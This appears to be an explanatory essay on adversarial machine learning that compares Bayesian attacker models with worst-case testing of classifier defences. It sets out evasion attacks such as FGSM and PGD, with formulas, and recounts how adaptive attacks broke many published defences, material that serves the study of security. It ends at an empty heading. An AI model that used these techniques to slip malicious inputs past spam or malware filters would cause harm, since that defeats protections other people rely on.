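# Whether modelling attackers probabilistically protects machine learning against attackers who know the defence

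## Attacks on classifiers and the kinds of uncertainty involved

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Much of it concerns classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or files into malware and harmless software. Spammers and malware writers alter their inputs to make the classifier err. Some defenders look for a classifier that stays accurate under the most damaging alteration an attacker could make. Others write down a probability distribution over what attackers want, know and can do, and choose the classifier that does best on average under that distribution. Researchers disagree about whether this second approach still protects classifiers once attackers know how the defence works.

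*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a standard vocabulary for the field published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A poisoning attack corrupts the data a model learns from. An evasion attack changes an input so that an already trained model misclassifies it. For example, a spammer might pad a message with words common in legitimate mail.

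### How an evasion attack works

The usual demonstration uses MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. In their review *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) trained a fairly simple neural network that classified 99% of the digits correctly. Accuracy fell to 62% when they altered the images with a one-step attack. In the example they print, the altered 2 still looks like a 2 to a person, but the network classifies it as a 7.

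They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training a network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss. The attacker uses the same calculus to increase the loss by adjusting the image, with the parameters fixed.

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and x′ is the attacked image. The correct label is y and the network's parameters are θ. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Each entry of the gradient ∇ₓ L measures how fast the loss rises as one pixel's value rises, and the sign function replaces that entry with +1 or −1 to match its sign. The attack moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, so ε sets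 the attack's strength.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the large effect of such small changes to the nearly linear behaviour of these networks. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n pixels, and the weights have average magnitude m, the attack shifts the sum by εmn. With 784 pixels, an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the sum moves by 19.6, although no pixel moves by more than a quarter of its range. The attacker's changes all push the sum in the same direction, whereas random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. For a purely linear model that tells 3s from 7s, the one-step attack is the best possible one, and at ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

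The 62% figure is given without a value of ε, so it is not a general measure of what one gradient step can do. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that the same kind of attack, at ε = 0.3, reduced an undefended MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. Such figures should be reported with a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) states that success rates are not directly comparable across different threat models.

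One step is also a crude search. FGSM treats the loss as if it were a straight slope, and real losses bend. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

In this formula, xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step length. If a step takes the image outside the allowed set, the projection Π moves it to the nearest image in the set. This set usually contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of length 0.01 from a random starting point, with ε = 0.3.

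The extra search makes the attack more successful. One network trained specifically to resist attack kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 random restarts, all at the same ε. Accuracy under any particular attack is therefore only an upper bound on accuracy under the best attack, and testing with a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is.

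That network came from adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs attacked during training. The aim is a worst-case defence, the one whose loss under its most damaging attack is smallest:

minimise over θ the average, over examples (x, y), of max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

where δ is the change the attacker makes. The inner maximum is hard to compute, so the result depends on which attack stands in for it. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM images at large ε, the networks learned to handle those images and showed no robustness at all to PGD. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, describe one-step training in a way that connects it with probability models. Write p(x′|x) for the adversarial channel, the probability that an original x arrives as x′. Training on FGSM images amounts to putting all of that probability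 on a single x′. The defender has in effect made a very confident forecast of the attack, and PGD does something else.

### What the attacker knows and whether he adapts

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows the model and the defence in full. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the training data but not the parameters. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box tests are the most common in the robustness literature because they permit the strongest attacks and so measure a defence most accurately. Rios Insua and colleagues object that in practice hardly anyone except an insider has perfect knowledge.

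Whether an attacker adapts is separate from how much he knows about the model. An oblivious attacker does not know that a defence is present. An adaptive attacker designs his attack after the defender has fixed her defence, and uses whatever he knows about it. An attacker who knows every parameter of the base classifier, the model before the defender adds a defence, is still oblivious if he does not know that a detector has been added. An attacker can also be adaptive with rather little knowledge. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes an attacker who knows the type of defence but not its parameters. He trains a substitute in the same way on other data and attacks the substitute, and the result often fools the original too.

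Papers conflate an attacker's knowledge of the model with knowledge of the defence, and so use terms inconsistently. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) uses "black-box" for an attacker who is unaware of the defence. *Gradient Similarity* (2018) uses "grey-box" for an attacker who has the network's parameters and architecture but is also unaware of the defence. A survey of detectors, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), lists knowledge of the model and knowledge of the detector separately, which is better practice. Without that separation, a reader who sees "robust to black-box attacks" cannot tell whether the attacker lacked access to the model or did not know about the defence.

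One of Carlini and Wagner's experiments shows how much a defence's success can depend on whether the attacker knows about it. The defence they tested adds an eleventh class, "adversarial", to the ten digits. Its designers attack a base classifier, label the attacked images with the new class, and train a second network on the original and attacked images together. Carlini and Wagner first made attacks against the base classifier, as an attacker unaware of the defence would, and the defended classifier flagged 98.5% of them. They then ran the same attack algorithm again, changing only the network whose gradients it followed, from the base classifier to the defended one. This attack succeeded every time, and the average distance between original and attacked image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26, about 10%.

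### Prior, posterior and expected utility

A made-up email filter can illustrate the few ideas needed here from Bayesian decision theory. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 emails are malicious, and that a certain phrase appears in 180 of the malicious ones and 70 of the 700 harmless ones. The filter owner's prior, the probability she gives an email of being malicious before looking at it, is 30%. If she finds the phrase, she revises that to 180 out of 250, or 72%, which is her posterior. If she doesn't find it, her posterior is 120 out of 750, or 16%.

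To choose an action, she also needs to know each outcome's utility, which is how good or bad it is. Suppose she loses 2 by letting a malicious email through and 1 by blocking a harmless one. Expected utility is the average utility over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. She chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is also the one with the lowest expected loss. For an email with the phrase, letting it through has an expected loss of 0.72 × 2 = 1.44 and blocking it 0.28, so she blocks it. Without the phrase, letting it through has an expected loss of 0.32 and blocking it 0.84, so she lets it through. Over 1,000 emails, she lets 120 malicious ones through and blocks 70 harmless ones, for a loss of 120 × 2 + 70 × 1 = 310, compared with 600 with no filter.

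None of this yet allows for senders who read about the filter and delete the phrase.

### Three kinds of uncertainty that share a name

The defender may be uncertain about the attacker, which is the kind of uncertainty in dispute. She does not know how many senders will delete the phrase, so she assigns probabilities to the possibilities, which gives her an attacker-distribution model. Suppose she expects half of the 180 senders to delete it. The posterior for an email with the phrase drops to 90 out of 160, or 56%, and for an email without it rises to 210 out of 840, or 25%. Blocking is worthwhile above one in three, so she keeps her rule and expects a loss of 490. If all 180 delete the phrase, the rule catches none of them and still blocks 70 harmless emails. Her loss is then 670, more than with no filter at all. The filter is worth having only if fewer than about 81% of the senders delete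 the phrase, so a distribution that ignores their reasons for adapting can mislead her badly.

She may also be uncertain about the model's parameters. Many settings of θ fit a finite set of training data about equally well. Instead of picking one, a Bayesian classifier keeps a posterior over all of them and averages their predictions:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | data) dθ

This formula has no term for the attacker. With enough data, the posterior over θ can become very narrow even if the defender knows nothing about who is attacking her or why. The averaging also doesn't conceal anything by itself, because in practice the defender stores a finite set of parameter samples, and an attacker who has them can compute the average and its gradient much as he would for a single network.

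When the defender randomises the defence, for example by shifting or cropping each image at random before classifying it, the attacker is uncertain, not the defender. This works even if the defender knows exactly what the attacker wants, and the attacker remains uncertain even if the design leaks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines a white-box attacker as someone who has full access to the network and the defence, and who knows the distribution of the test-time randomness but not the draw. Such an attacker can still look for an image that fools the classifier on average over the draws. Rios Insua and colleagues class randomised responses as security by obscurity. That seems too harsh for randomness drawn afresh for each input, which Carlini and colleagues accept as a legitimate secret so long as its distribution is public. They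 would not accept a single random vector added to every output, because an attacker could work it out by comparing the observed output with the expected one.

These distinctions matter when someone reports that a "Bayesian" defence worked. For example, the large-scale training method of Gallego and colleagues expresses uncertainty about the attacker by drawing the strength of the simulated attack and the number of steps from probability distributions, and by adding noise to the attacked images. It also samples the network's parameters, to represent the defender's belief that the attacker does not know them. But this sampling uses a posterior over the parameters, and the finished classifier averages its predictions over that posterior. If the classifier resists attack better than one with ordinary adversarial training, the improvement may come from the attacker distribution or from the averaging,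 and comparing the two complete methods cannot show which.

### The question in exact form

Let C(d, a) be the defender's loss when defence d meets attack a. As in Rios Insua and colleagues' treatment of white-box attacks, the defender commits to d, and the attacker observes it before acting. The attacker's best response, b(d), is the attack that serves him best against d.

A defender with an attacker distribution holds probabilities p(a|d), her forecast of what attackers will do when they face d. Adversarial risk analysis, a Bayesian method, obtains them by simulating the attacker's own decision. She then chooses the defence d₁ that minimises her expected loss, the sum over attacks of p(a|d) · C(d, a). Her rival chooses a defence d₀ without any such distribution, either by ordinary training that ignores attackers or by looking for the worst-case defence. The attacker knows whichever defence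 he faces and optimises against it. The question is whether

C(d₁, b(d₁)) < C(d₀, b(d₀)).

Each side of the inequality includes an attack made against that side's own classifier. Building attacks against one classifier and replaying them on the other does not measure these quantities, and neither does the loss the defender expects under her own forecast. In the email example, the owner who expects half the senders to delete the phrase whatever she does forecasts a loss of 490, but the left-hand side is 670. The right-hand side, with no filter, is 600, so the inequality fails. If she had foreseen that nearly everyone would delete the phrase once she began to block it, she would also have chosen no filter, and the two sides would be equal.

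## The case for a probability model of the attacker

Most of the case for attacker distributions comes from a group of statisticians around the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, including David Ríos Insua, Roi Naveiro, Víctor Gallego and Pablo Arce, with Fabrizio Ruggeri in Milan. They start by criticising the use of game theory. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues described classification under attack as a game between a classifier and an adversary, and most later work kept that framing. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial classification* that solving the game in principle means finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player gains by changing only their own. Equilibria of games this large are very hard to compute, so Dalvi and colleagues had the players take turns. The classifier's owner first trains as if nobody tampers with the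 data. The adversary then works out the best attack on that classifier, the owner trains the best classifier against that attack, and so on.

### The objection to common knowledge

The owner can work out the adversary's best attack only if she knows what he gains when she misses a malicious item and what he loses by making each alteration. Game theorists usually assume that she does, because they assume common knowledge, in which each side knows the other's utilities and beliefs and knows that this is known. Dalvi and colleagues themselves called the assumption very strong. Naveiro and colleagues call it unrealistic in security, where adversaries have good reason to hide what they want. The only earlier attempt they found to relax it, by Großhans and colleagues (2013), dealt with regression, not classification.

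Under common knowledge, the owner knows the adversary's utilities and beliefs exactly, so she can list the inputs he would change into a given x′ and give each of those changes probability 1 and every other change probability 0. A small error about his utilities or beliefs can then make her loss much larger than she expects. In the email example, suppose a delivered email is worth 1 to a sender, and deleting the suspicious phrase reduces that value by c, because the phrase helps to persuade recipients. Once the owner blocks the phrase, a sender who keeps it gets nothing and a sender who deletes it gets 1 − c, so he deletes it if c is below 1. An owner who takes c to be 1.1 predicts that nobody will delete the phrase and expects a loss of 310. If c is really 0.9, all 180 senders delete it and she loses 670. Rios Insua and colleagues cite Ekin and colleagues (2019), who found this kind of instability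 in game-theoretic solutions built on point estimates.

The objection is narrower when the attacker sees the defence before he acts. He doesn't need to know the defender's utilities, because he can observe what she did, but she still needs to know his. The objection hardly applies to worst-case defences such as adversarial training, whose designers replace the attacker's unknown utility with the negative of the defender's. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues raise a different objection to such solutions, which they call pessimistic and expensive because many opponents are less ruthless and less calculating than the solutions assume. They also concede that none of their criticisms of game theory is decisive, and that game theorists have worked hard to answer them.

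### From the attacker's decision to a forecast

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) keeps the idea that the attacker chooses what serves him best and drops the assumption that the defender knows what that is. Rios Insua and colleagues set it out in a model with two moves, which they call sequential Defend-Attack. The defender chooses d. The attacker sees d and chooses a, and an outcome s follows that neither of them fully controls. His expected utility is

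ψ_A(d, a) = ∫ u_A(a, s) p_A(s|d, a) ds

where u_A(a, s) is the value he puts on outcome s after attack a, and p_A(s|d, a) is the probability he gives to that outcome. His best response b(d) is the attack with the highest ψ_A(d, a). A game theorist who knew u_A and p_A would compute b(d) for every defence and choose the defence with the smallest loss C(d, b(d)).

The ARA defender doesn't know u_A or p_A, so she writes down a probability distribution F over pairs (U_A, P_A). The capitals mark quantities that are random from her point of view. Each pair drawn from F describes one possible attacker, with his own expected utility Ψ_A(d, a) and his own best response. Her forecast is the probability that a randomly drawn attacker would find a the best thing to do:

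p_D(a|d) = Pr_F [ a = argmax over a′ of Ψ_A(d, a′) ]

The subscript D means the probability is the defender's. In practice she estimates it by simulation. She fixes d, draws perhaps 10,000 attackers from F, solves each one's problem and counts how many choose each attack. If 1,200 choose a, her estimate of p_D(a|d) is 0.12. She repeats this for every defence she is considering and chooses the one that minimises the sum over attacks of p_D(a|d) · C(d, a).

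Suppose the email owner thinks c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. She expects that no sender will delete the phrase if she has no filter and that half will if she blocks it. She could instead block emails with a certain kind of payment link. The link appears in 120 of the 300 malicious emails and 40 of the 700 harmless ones, so it catches less than the phrase does. But a fraudster who removes it loses most of his income, and she puts that cost between 0.8 and 2.8. She therefore expects only 10% of the senders to remove it.

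| Defence | Loss if no sender adapts | Loss she expects | Loss if every sender adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Block the phrase | 310 | 490 | 670 |
| Block the payment link | 400 | 424 | 640 |

An owner who ignores how senders might adapt blocks the phrase. One who prepares for the worst case installs no filter, because she assumes senders would remove the link even if that ruined their business. An owner who uses adversarial risk analysis (ARA) blocks the link.

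Every sender in her simulation has seen the filter and does the best he can against it. She is uncertain only about what the changes cost him. If her guess about those costs is roughly right, she will also lose roughly 424 to real senders who know the rule and optimise against it, and blocking the link beats having no filter as long as fewer than 83% of them find the link worth removing. Rios Insua and colleagues match this two-move template to white-box attacks, which they think are rare. Because the forecast is conditional on the defence, d, a defender who uses the template as written has already allowed for an attacker who knows d. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss attacker distributions on the ground that they assume an ignorant attacker.

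Banks and colleagues also prove that in this two-move game ARA gives the same answer as John Harsanyi's (1967) theory of games of incomplete information, in which each player has a type that only that player knows. If the attacker has type τ with probability π(τ), Harsanyi's defender minimises the sum over types of π(τ) · C(d, b(d, τ)), where b(d, τ) is that type's best response to d. The probabilities of all the types that respond to d with attack a add up to p_D(a|d), so the sum over types becomes the ARA sum over attacks. Game theorists call such models Bayesian Stackelberg games. ARA therefore differs from game theory less than the rhetoric about common knowledge suggests, at least where the attacker moves second. In that case, ARA adds a procedure for building the types and their probabilities from statements about goals, costs and beliefs.

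### Reasoning about the opponent's reasoning

The two theories differ when the attacker can't see the defence. Rios Insua and colleagues treat this case as a game of simultaneous moves and match it to black-box attacks. The attacker has to guess d, so the defender has to forecast that guess. For example, a sender who ignores filters writes his usual email, and an owner who expects this blocks the phrase. A sender who expects the block deletes the phrase, and an owner who expects the deletion stops looking for it. Stahl and Wilson (1994) called this level-k thinking, where k counts the steps of reasoning about what the other side thinks.

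Each step adds to what the defender must assess. At the first step, she needs distributions over the attacker's utilities, his beliefs about outcomes and his beliefs about her choice. To derive his beliefs about her choice instead of guessing them, she needs three more distributions, for the utilities and the two kinds of belief that he attributes to her. These papers recommend stopping at the level where she has no further information and using a non-informative distribution there, one that favours no possibility over another. Banks and colleagues note that people in empirical studies rarely reason beyond level 2 outside highly structured games such as chess. The defender also doesn't have to choose a single level. She might give probability 1/3 each to an attacker who seeks an equilibrium, one who doesn't reason strategically and one who reasons a single step ahead, and forecast with the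 mixture.

In the white-box template, the attacker sees d and doesn't need to guess it, so this regress does not arise, but it reappears in the group's classification algorithms.

### Classifying an input by imagining where it came from

The first of these algorithms, by Naveiro and colleagues, handles two classes, malicious and harmless. It rests on the assumption that only malicious senders alter what they send. A harmless x′ is then exactly what its sender wrote, while a malicious x′ could have started as any x that an attacker would turn into x′. So the defender compares

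p(−) · p(x′|−) with p(+) · Σₓ p(x→x′|x, +) · p(x|+)

after weighting each side by the cost of the corresponding mistake. Here + means malicious, − means harmless, and p(x→x′|x, +) is her forecast that an attacker holding x will change it to x′. The email owner did this sum when she expected half the senders to delete the phrase and raised her posterior for an email without it from 16% to 25%.

The method handles only two classes and needs an explicit model of how inputs in each class are distributed, which many good classifiers don't provide. Gallego and colleagues removed both limits with an algorithm they call AB-ACRA. It uses approximate Bayesian computation, which draws samples from a distribution that one can simulate but can't write down. When an input x′ arrives, the defender proceeds as follows:

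1. She draws a possible original x from a model of clean inputs, which she has fitted to training data that nobody has tampered with.
2. She draws a class for x, using the base classifier's probabilities.
3. If the class is harmless, she leaves x alone. If it is malicious, she draws an attacker, meaning a set of utilities and a set of beliefs about what verdict each possible input would receive. She then computes the altered input that maximises this attacker's expected utility.
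4. She compares the result with x′. If the two are close enough, she keeps x. Otherwise she discards it and starts again.
5. Once she has kept enough originals, she averages the base classifier's probabilities over them and picks the class with the highest expected utility.

The sampling works because an original x survives step 4 with a frequency proportional to p(x) · p(x′|x), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to p(x|x′), the distribution of originals given what arrived. The sampling is exact if she keeps x only when the simulated result equals x′. In the malware example from Gallego and colleagues, each program has 76 yes-or-no features, which makes exact matches too rare, so they compare only the 12 most influential features and tolerate a small mismatch. They report that accuracy on attacked malware rose from 52% to 66%.

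Step 5 contains a mistake, as the email example shows. Of 1,000 simulated emails, 840 arrive without the phrase: 750 that never had it and 90 whose senders deleted it. Averaging the base classifier's probabilities over these originals gives (750 × 0.16 + 90 × 0.72) / 840, or 22%, while the correct posterior is 25%. For an email that still has the phrase, the average is 72% and the correct figure is 56%. The errors arise because the average ignores the evidence that an alteration, or the lack of one, provides about the sender. If only malicious senders alter their emails, an email whose phrase was deleted is certainly malicious, and one that still has the phrase is more likely to be harmless than the base classifier estimates. The defender could correct this by keeping the class she drew in step 2 with each surviving original and counting those classes in step 5. Neither error changes her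 decision here, since she blocks an email whenever the probability that it is malicious exceeds one in three.

The attacker's beliefs in step 3 raise a more serious question. He wants an input that the defender will call harmless, so the simulation has to specify how likely he thinks that verdict is for every candidate z. Gallego and colleagues use a heuristic that takes the inputs that might plausibly have been altered to produce z, for instance all those that differ from it in one feature, and averages the base classifier's probabilities over them. They then draw the attacker's belief from a distribution centred on that average. The base classifier was trained in the ordinary way on clean data, so the simulated attackers are trying to fool something close to the undefended system, and the forecast no longer depends on d, as the template's did. The defender's real verdict comes from all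 five steps. An attacker who knew that the defender was running AB-ACRA would judge each candidate by AB-ACRA's own verdict, and might well choose a different input.

Naveiro and colleagues are aware of the difficulty. To give the attacker accurate beliefs about the defended classifier, they would have to specify what he thinks about the defender's forecast of his attack. That is the next level of the hierarchy, and they treat their heuristic as the first stage. The Bayesian argument allows another round, in which the simulated attackers face the first-round version of AB-ACRA, but the amount of computation is an obstacle. With 76 features and one permitted change, there are 77 candidates, counting no change, and each simulated attacker would have to run the whole sampling procedure on every one.

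### The adversarial channel

For images, even one round is infeasible, because almost no simulated image would resemble the one that arrived. Gallego and colleagues therefore have a version for large models that simulates the attack that turns x into x′ during training, instead of inferring x from x′, which is harder. This version also restores the dependence on d, because the simulated attacker follows the gradients of the classifier being trained and so responds to the current defence at each step.

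*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) combines both directions. Its central component is the adversarial channel, p(x′|x, θ), which depends on the model's parameters θ to allow for an attacker with access to the model. The defender chooses the channel's form to match her beliefs about the attacker. It can be plain Gaussian noise, a standard attack such as PGD with random settings, a mixture of several attacks, or a separate neural network that learns to produce attacks.

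In the reactive form, the defender trains on clean data as usual and uses the channel when an input arrives. She assumes that the attack leaves the true label as it was, so the label depends on the unseen original. Her prediction is

p(y|x′, data) = average over θ of [ average over x given x′ and θ of p(y|x, θ) ]

Arce and colleagues implement this by using the training inputs as the possible originals. Each input xᵢ gets a weight proportional to p(x′|xᵢ, θ), the probability that the channel with settings θ turns it into x′. The defender has to store all the training data and compute the channel's probabilities, but there is no formula for these probabilities when the attack is iterative, as PGD is. AB-ACRA avoids the need for a formula by simulating and comparing, but it works poorly with many features. Arce and colleagues also describe an online variant, which gives more weight to settings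 of θ that make the observed x′ more probable.

The proactive form moves the channel into training. The defender now treats each training label as if it had been generated from an attacked version of its input:

p(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ) = ∫ p(yᵢ|x′ᵢ, θ) p(x′ᵢ|xᵢ, θ) dx′ᵢ

Parameters have a high likelihood only if they favour the right label across the range of attacks that the channel produces. The defender computes a posterior over θ from this likelihood, then classifies incoming inputs as usual, without needing a model of clean inputs or the training data. Arce and colleagues show that, for a simple linear model, the predictions of the two forms can agree on every input only if the channel adds no noise.

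Two well-known defences are special cases of this approach. The first is adversarial training. In the proactive form, if the channel puts all its probability on x*ᵢ, the most damaging input within the allowed set, the integral reduces to p(yᵢ|x*ᵢ, θ). If the defender then keeps only the most probable θ, under a prior that favours no value, she is minimising the worst-case loss, as in adversarial training. In Bayesian terms, a defender who trains this way is certain that the attacker wants to maximise her loss, that she knows the limits on his changes, and that he will find the optimum.

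Randomised smoothing, as Cohen and colleagues described it in 2019, can be derived from the reactive form. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority verdict. Suppose that the channel adds Gaussian noise with variance σ², that all originals are equally likely beforehand, and that the defender again keeps a single θ. Because a Gaussian is symmetric, the original given x′ then has a Gaussian distribution centred on x′. Averaging over possible originals is therefore the same as averaging over noisy copies of x′, except that the defender averages probabilities where Cohen and colleagues count votes. Smoothing also guarantees that the verdict will, with high probability, survive any change below a certain size. This guarantee holds whether or not attackers add Gaussian noise, so it does not depend on the channel being an accurate forecast of their behaviour.

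Between these extremes, it matters a good deal whether the defender averages probabilities or their logarithms. For example, nine in ten attacks on a training image might leave the correct label with probability 0.9, while the tenth lowers it to 0.001. The exact proactive likelihood averages the probabilities, which gives 0.81 and a loss (the negative logarithm) of 0.21. Arce and colleagues train on a more tractable bound that averages the logarithms, which gives a loss of 0.79. Adversarial training counts only the tenth attack, with a loss of 6.91. A defender who uses the exact likelihood therefore gives little weight to an attack that succeeds almost every time if she thinks it is rare. She is right to do so if attackers have their own reasons not to use it. But if they can see θ and would all choose that attack, 0.1 was a bad forecast. A channel that took their choice into account would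 put nearly all its probability on that attack, and the three losses would nearly agree.

### Realism, explicit assumptions and expected loss

Rios Insua and colleagues conclude that their framework is much more realistic than the game-theoretic one, because it doesn't require common knowledge, and that it produces more robust algorithms as a by-product. The claim about realism is persuasive when the alternative is a game with known payoffs. Nobody knows a fraudster's utility function, and a defender who admits this will at least not assign probability 0 to the fraudster's next move. The claim about robustness is empirical. In the version that *Statistical Science* published in 2024, Gallego and colleagues repeat it in general terms and say that they can make statistical classifiers robust against malicious attacks.

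Arce and colleagues put more weight on making assumptions explicit. A defender who writes down a channel states her beliefs about attackers, so a colleague can dispute each assumption. They hold other Bayesian defences to the same standard. In Bayesian Adversarial Learning, which Ye and Zhu proposed in 2018, a learner and an adversary take turns. The learner draws parameters with probability proportional to exp(−L), where L is the loss on the attacked data, and the adversary draws attacked data with probability proportional to exp(+L), less a penalty for large changes. Arce and colleagues prove that no single joint distribution has both of these as its conditionals. The learner's rule requires a joint distribution of the form exp(−L) times the prior on the parameters times a factor that depends only on the data. To match the adversary's rule, that factor would have to contain exp(2L), which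 also depends on the parameters. They add that their criticism is formal and does not assess how well the method works in practice.

The ARA defence has, by construction, the lowest expected loss under the defender's own forecast. For simultaneous games, Banks and colleagues add the modest guarantee that if the defender gives every attack a positive probability, no other defence can do at least as well against all attacks and better against some. Arce and colleagues report that training against a distribution of attacks can protect a classifier against kinds of attack that were absent from training.

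None of them claims to bound the defender's loss if the defender has misjudged the attacker. Banks and colleagues compare ARA to an employee asking her boss for a raise. She works out what he values and which criteria he will use, and if she has misread him, the outcome will probably disappoint her. Gallego and colleagues consider one attacker, who alters only malicious items and only after training is over. They leave to future work several attackers, random attacks and attempts to get legitimate items blocked.

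## The case for testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defender who has misjudged her attackers cannot discover the mistake from her own forecast of their behaviour. Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner, Anish Athalye, Florian Tramèr, Aleksander Mądry and others therefore test defences without such a forecast. They study the defence in full and try to break it within the defender's stated limits on what an attacker may change. If they succeed, her claim of robustness was false, whatever she believed about attackers' motives.

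### Kerckhoffs's principle

Their rule comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, and cryptographers now publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the same principle to classifiers. They think it unreasonable to expect a defence's algorithm to stay secret, even if the attacker can't see the model. The defender may keep a small secret only if she can replace it easily after a leak and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system.

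A cryptographic key meets both conditions. Keeping a classifier's parameters secret gives much less protection, because the attacker can train a substitute. Carlini and Wagner measured how well this works against the eleventh-class detector. They trained one defended network on each half of the training data, attacked the first, and found that the resulting images fooled the second 98% of the time. The attacker had to change the images more when he didn't know the parameters, with an average distance from the original of 5.3 compared with 2.26 when he did. But undefended networks gave almost the same result, 98% at a distance of 5.1, so hiding the parameters made the attack harder while the detector added almost nothing.

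Some researchers want systems tested against an informed attacker to learn whether they are likely to fail by chance. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but someone who knows the system and searches for failures may find one quickly. Carlini and colleagues argue that if even that person can't make the system fail, this is strong evidence that chance won't either. This argument doesn't depend on how likely real people are to attack.

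### The record of broken defences

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting attacked images, taken from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed against an attacker who used a stronger algorithm but knew nothing about the detector. Against an attacker who knew how the detector worked, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

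One of the detectors used principal component analysis, which represents each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered from those along which the training images vary most to those along which they vary least. Attacked MNIST digits used the last patterns unusually heavily. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are nearly always zero in MNIST because the digits sit in the middle of the frame. The usual attack programs put small values there, so the detector was picking up a side effect of those programs. An attacker who knew this could avoid the last patterns, and the difference did not appear at all on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes.

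The next year, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose designers claimed white-box robustness without proving it. They broke six completely and one partly. They did not break the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or a variant of it whose designers had claimed much less robustness.

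*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) describes attacks on two defences from that year's CVPR, a computer-vision conference. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the attacks reduced both defences to 0% accuracy without changing any pixel by more than 4/255 of its range, a tighter limit than the designers had considered. One defence passes each image through a denoiser, a network trained to remove the attacker's changes. Ordinary PGD defeated it when run on the denoiser and the classifier together.

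The denoiser's designers claimed security only against attackers who were unaware of it, whom they called "oblivious", a term from Carlini and Wagner. Athalye and Carlini replied that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place, so security against oblivious attacks "is not useful". Carlini and Wagner had included such attackers only to show that some detectors failed even against them. This case differs a little from the others because the attack went outside the threat model that the designers stated. Under the rule that Carlini and colleagues later set down, it therefore does not count as a break. It showed that the designers' claim was too narrow to be of much use, but not that it was false.

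Designers responded to the criticism. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the proportion of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke every one. Most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own, but at least three teams had not. The designers of twelve of the defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the other team did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen for variety, so the result does not estimate how many published defences would fail, but they did not leave out any that withstood their attacks.

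The following figures are for CIFAR-10. The first two come from Athalye and colleagues, and the rest come from Tramèr and colleagues. The attacker may change each pixel by up to about 0.031, except for ensemble diversity, where the limit is 0.01.

| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
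| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 44% |

The model underneath mixup inference had 42.5% accuracy under attack without the defence, so the defence had added almost nothing.

Some of these failures were mundane. For ensemble diversity, which trains several networks to differ in how they rank the wrong classes, the designers simply stopped searching for successful attacks too early. They tested the group with ten steps of PGD. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the length of each step, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell further to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250, and 7% with three attempts per image. They then added a different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original. This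 reduced accuracy to 5% and, after a few repeats, to 0%.

### Obfuscated gradients

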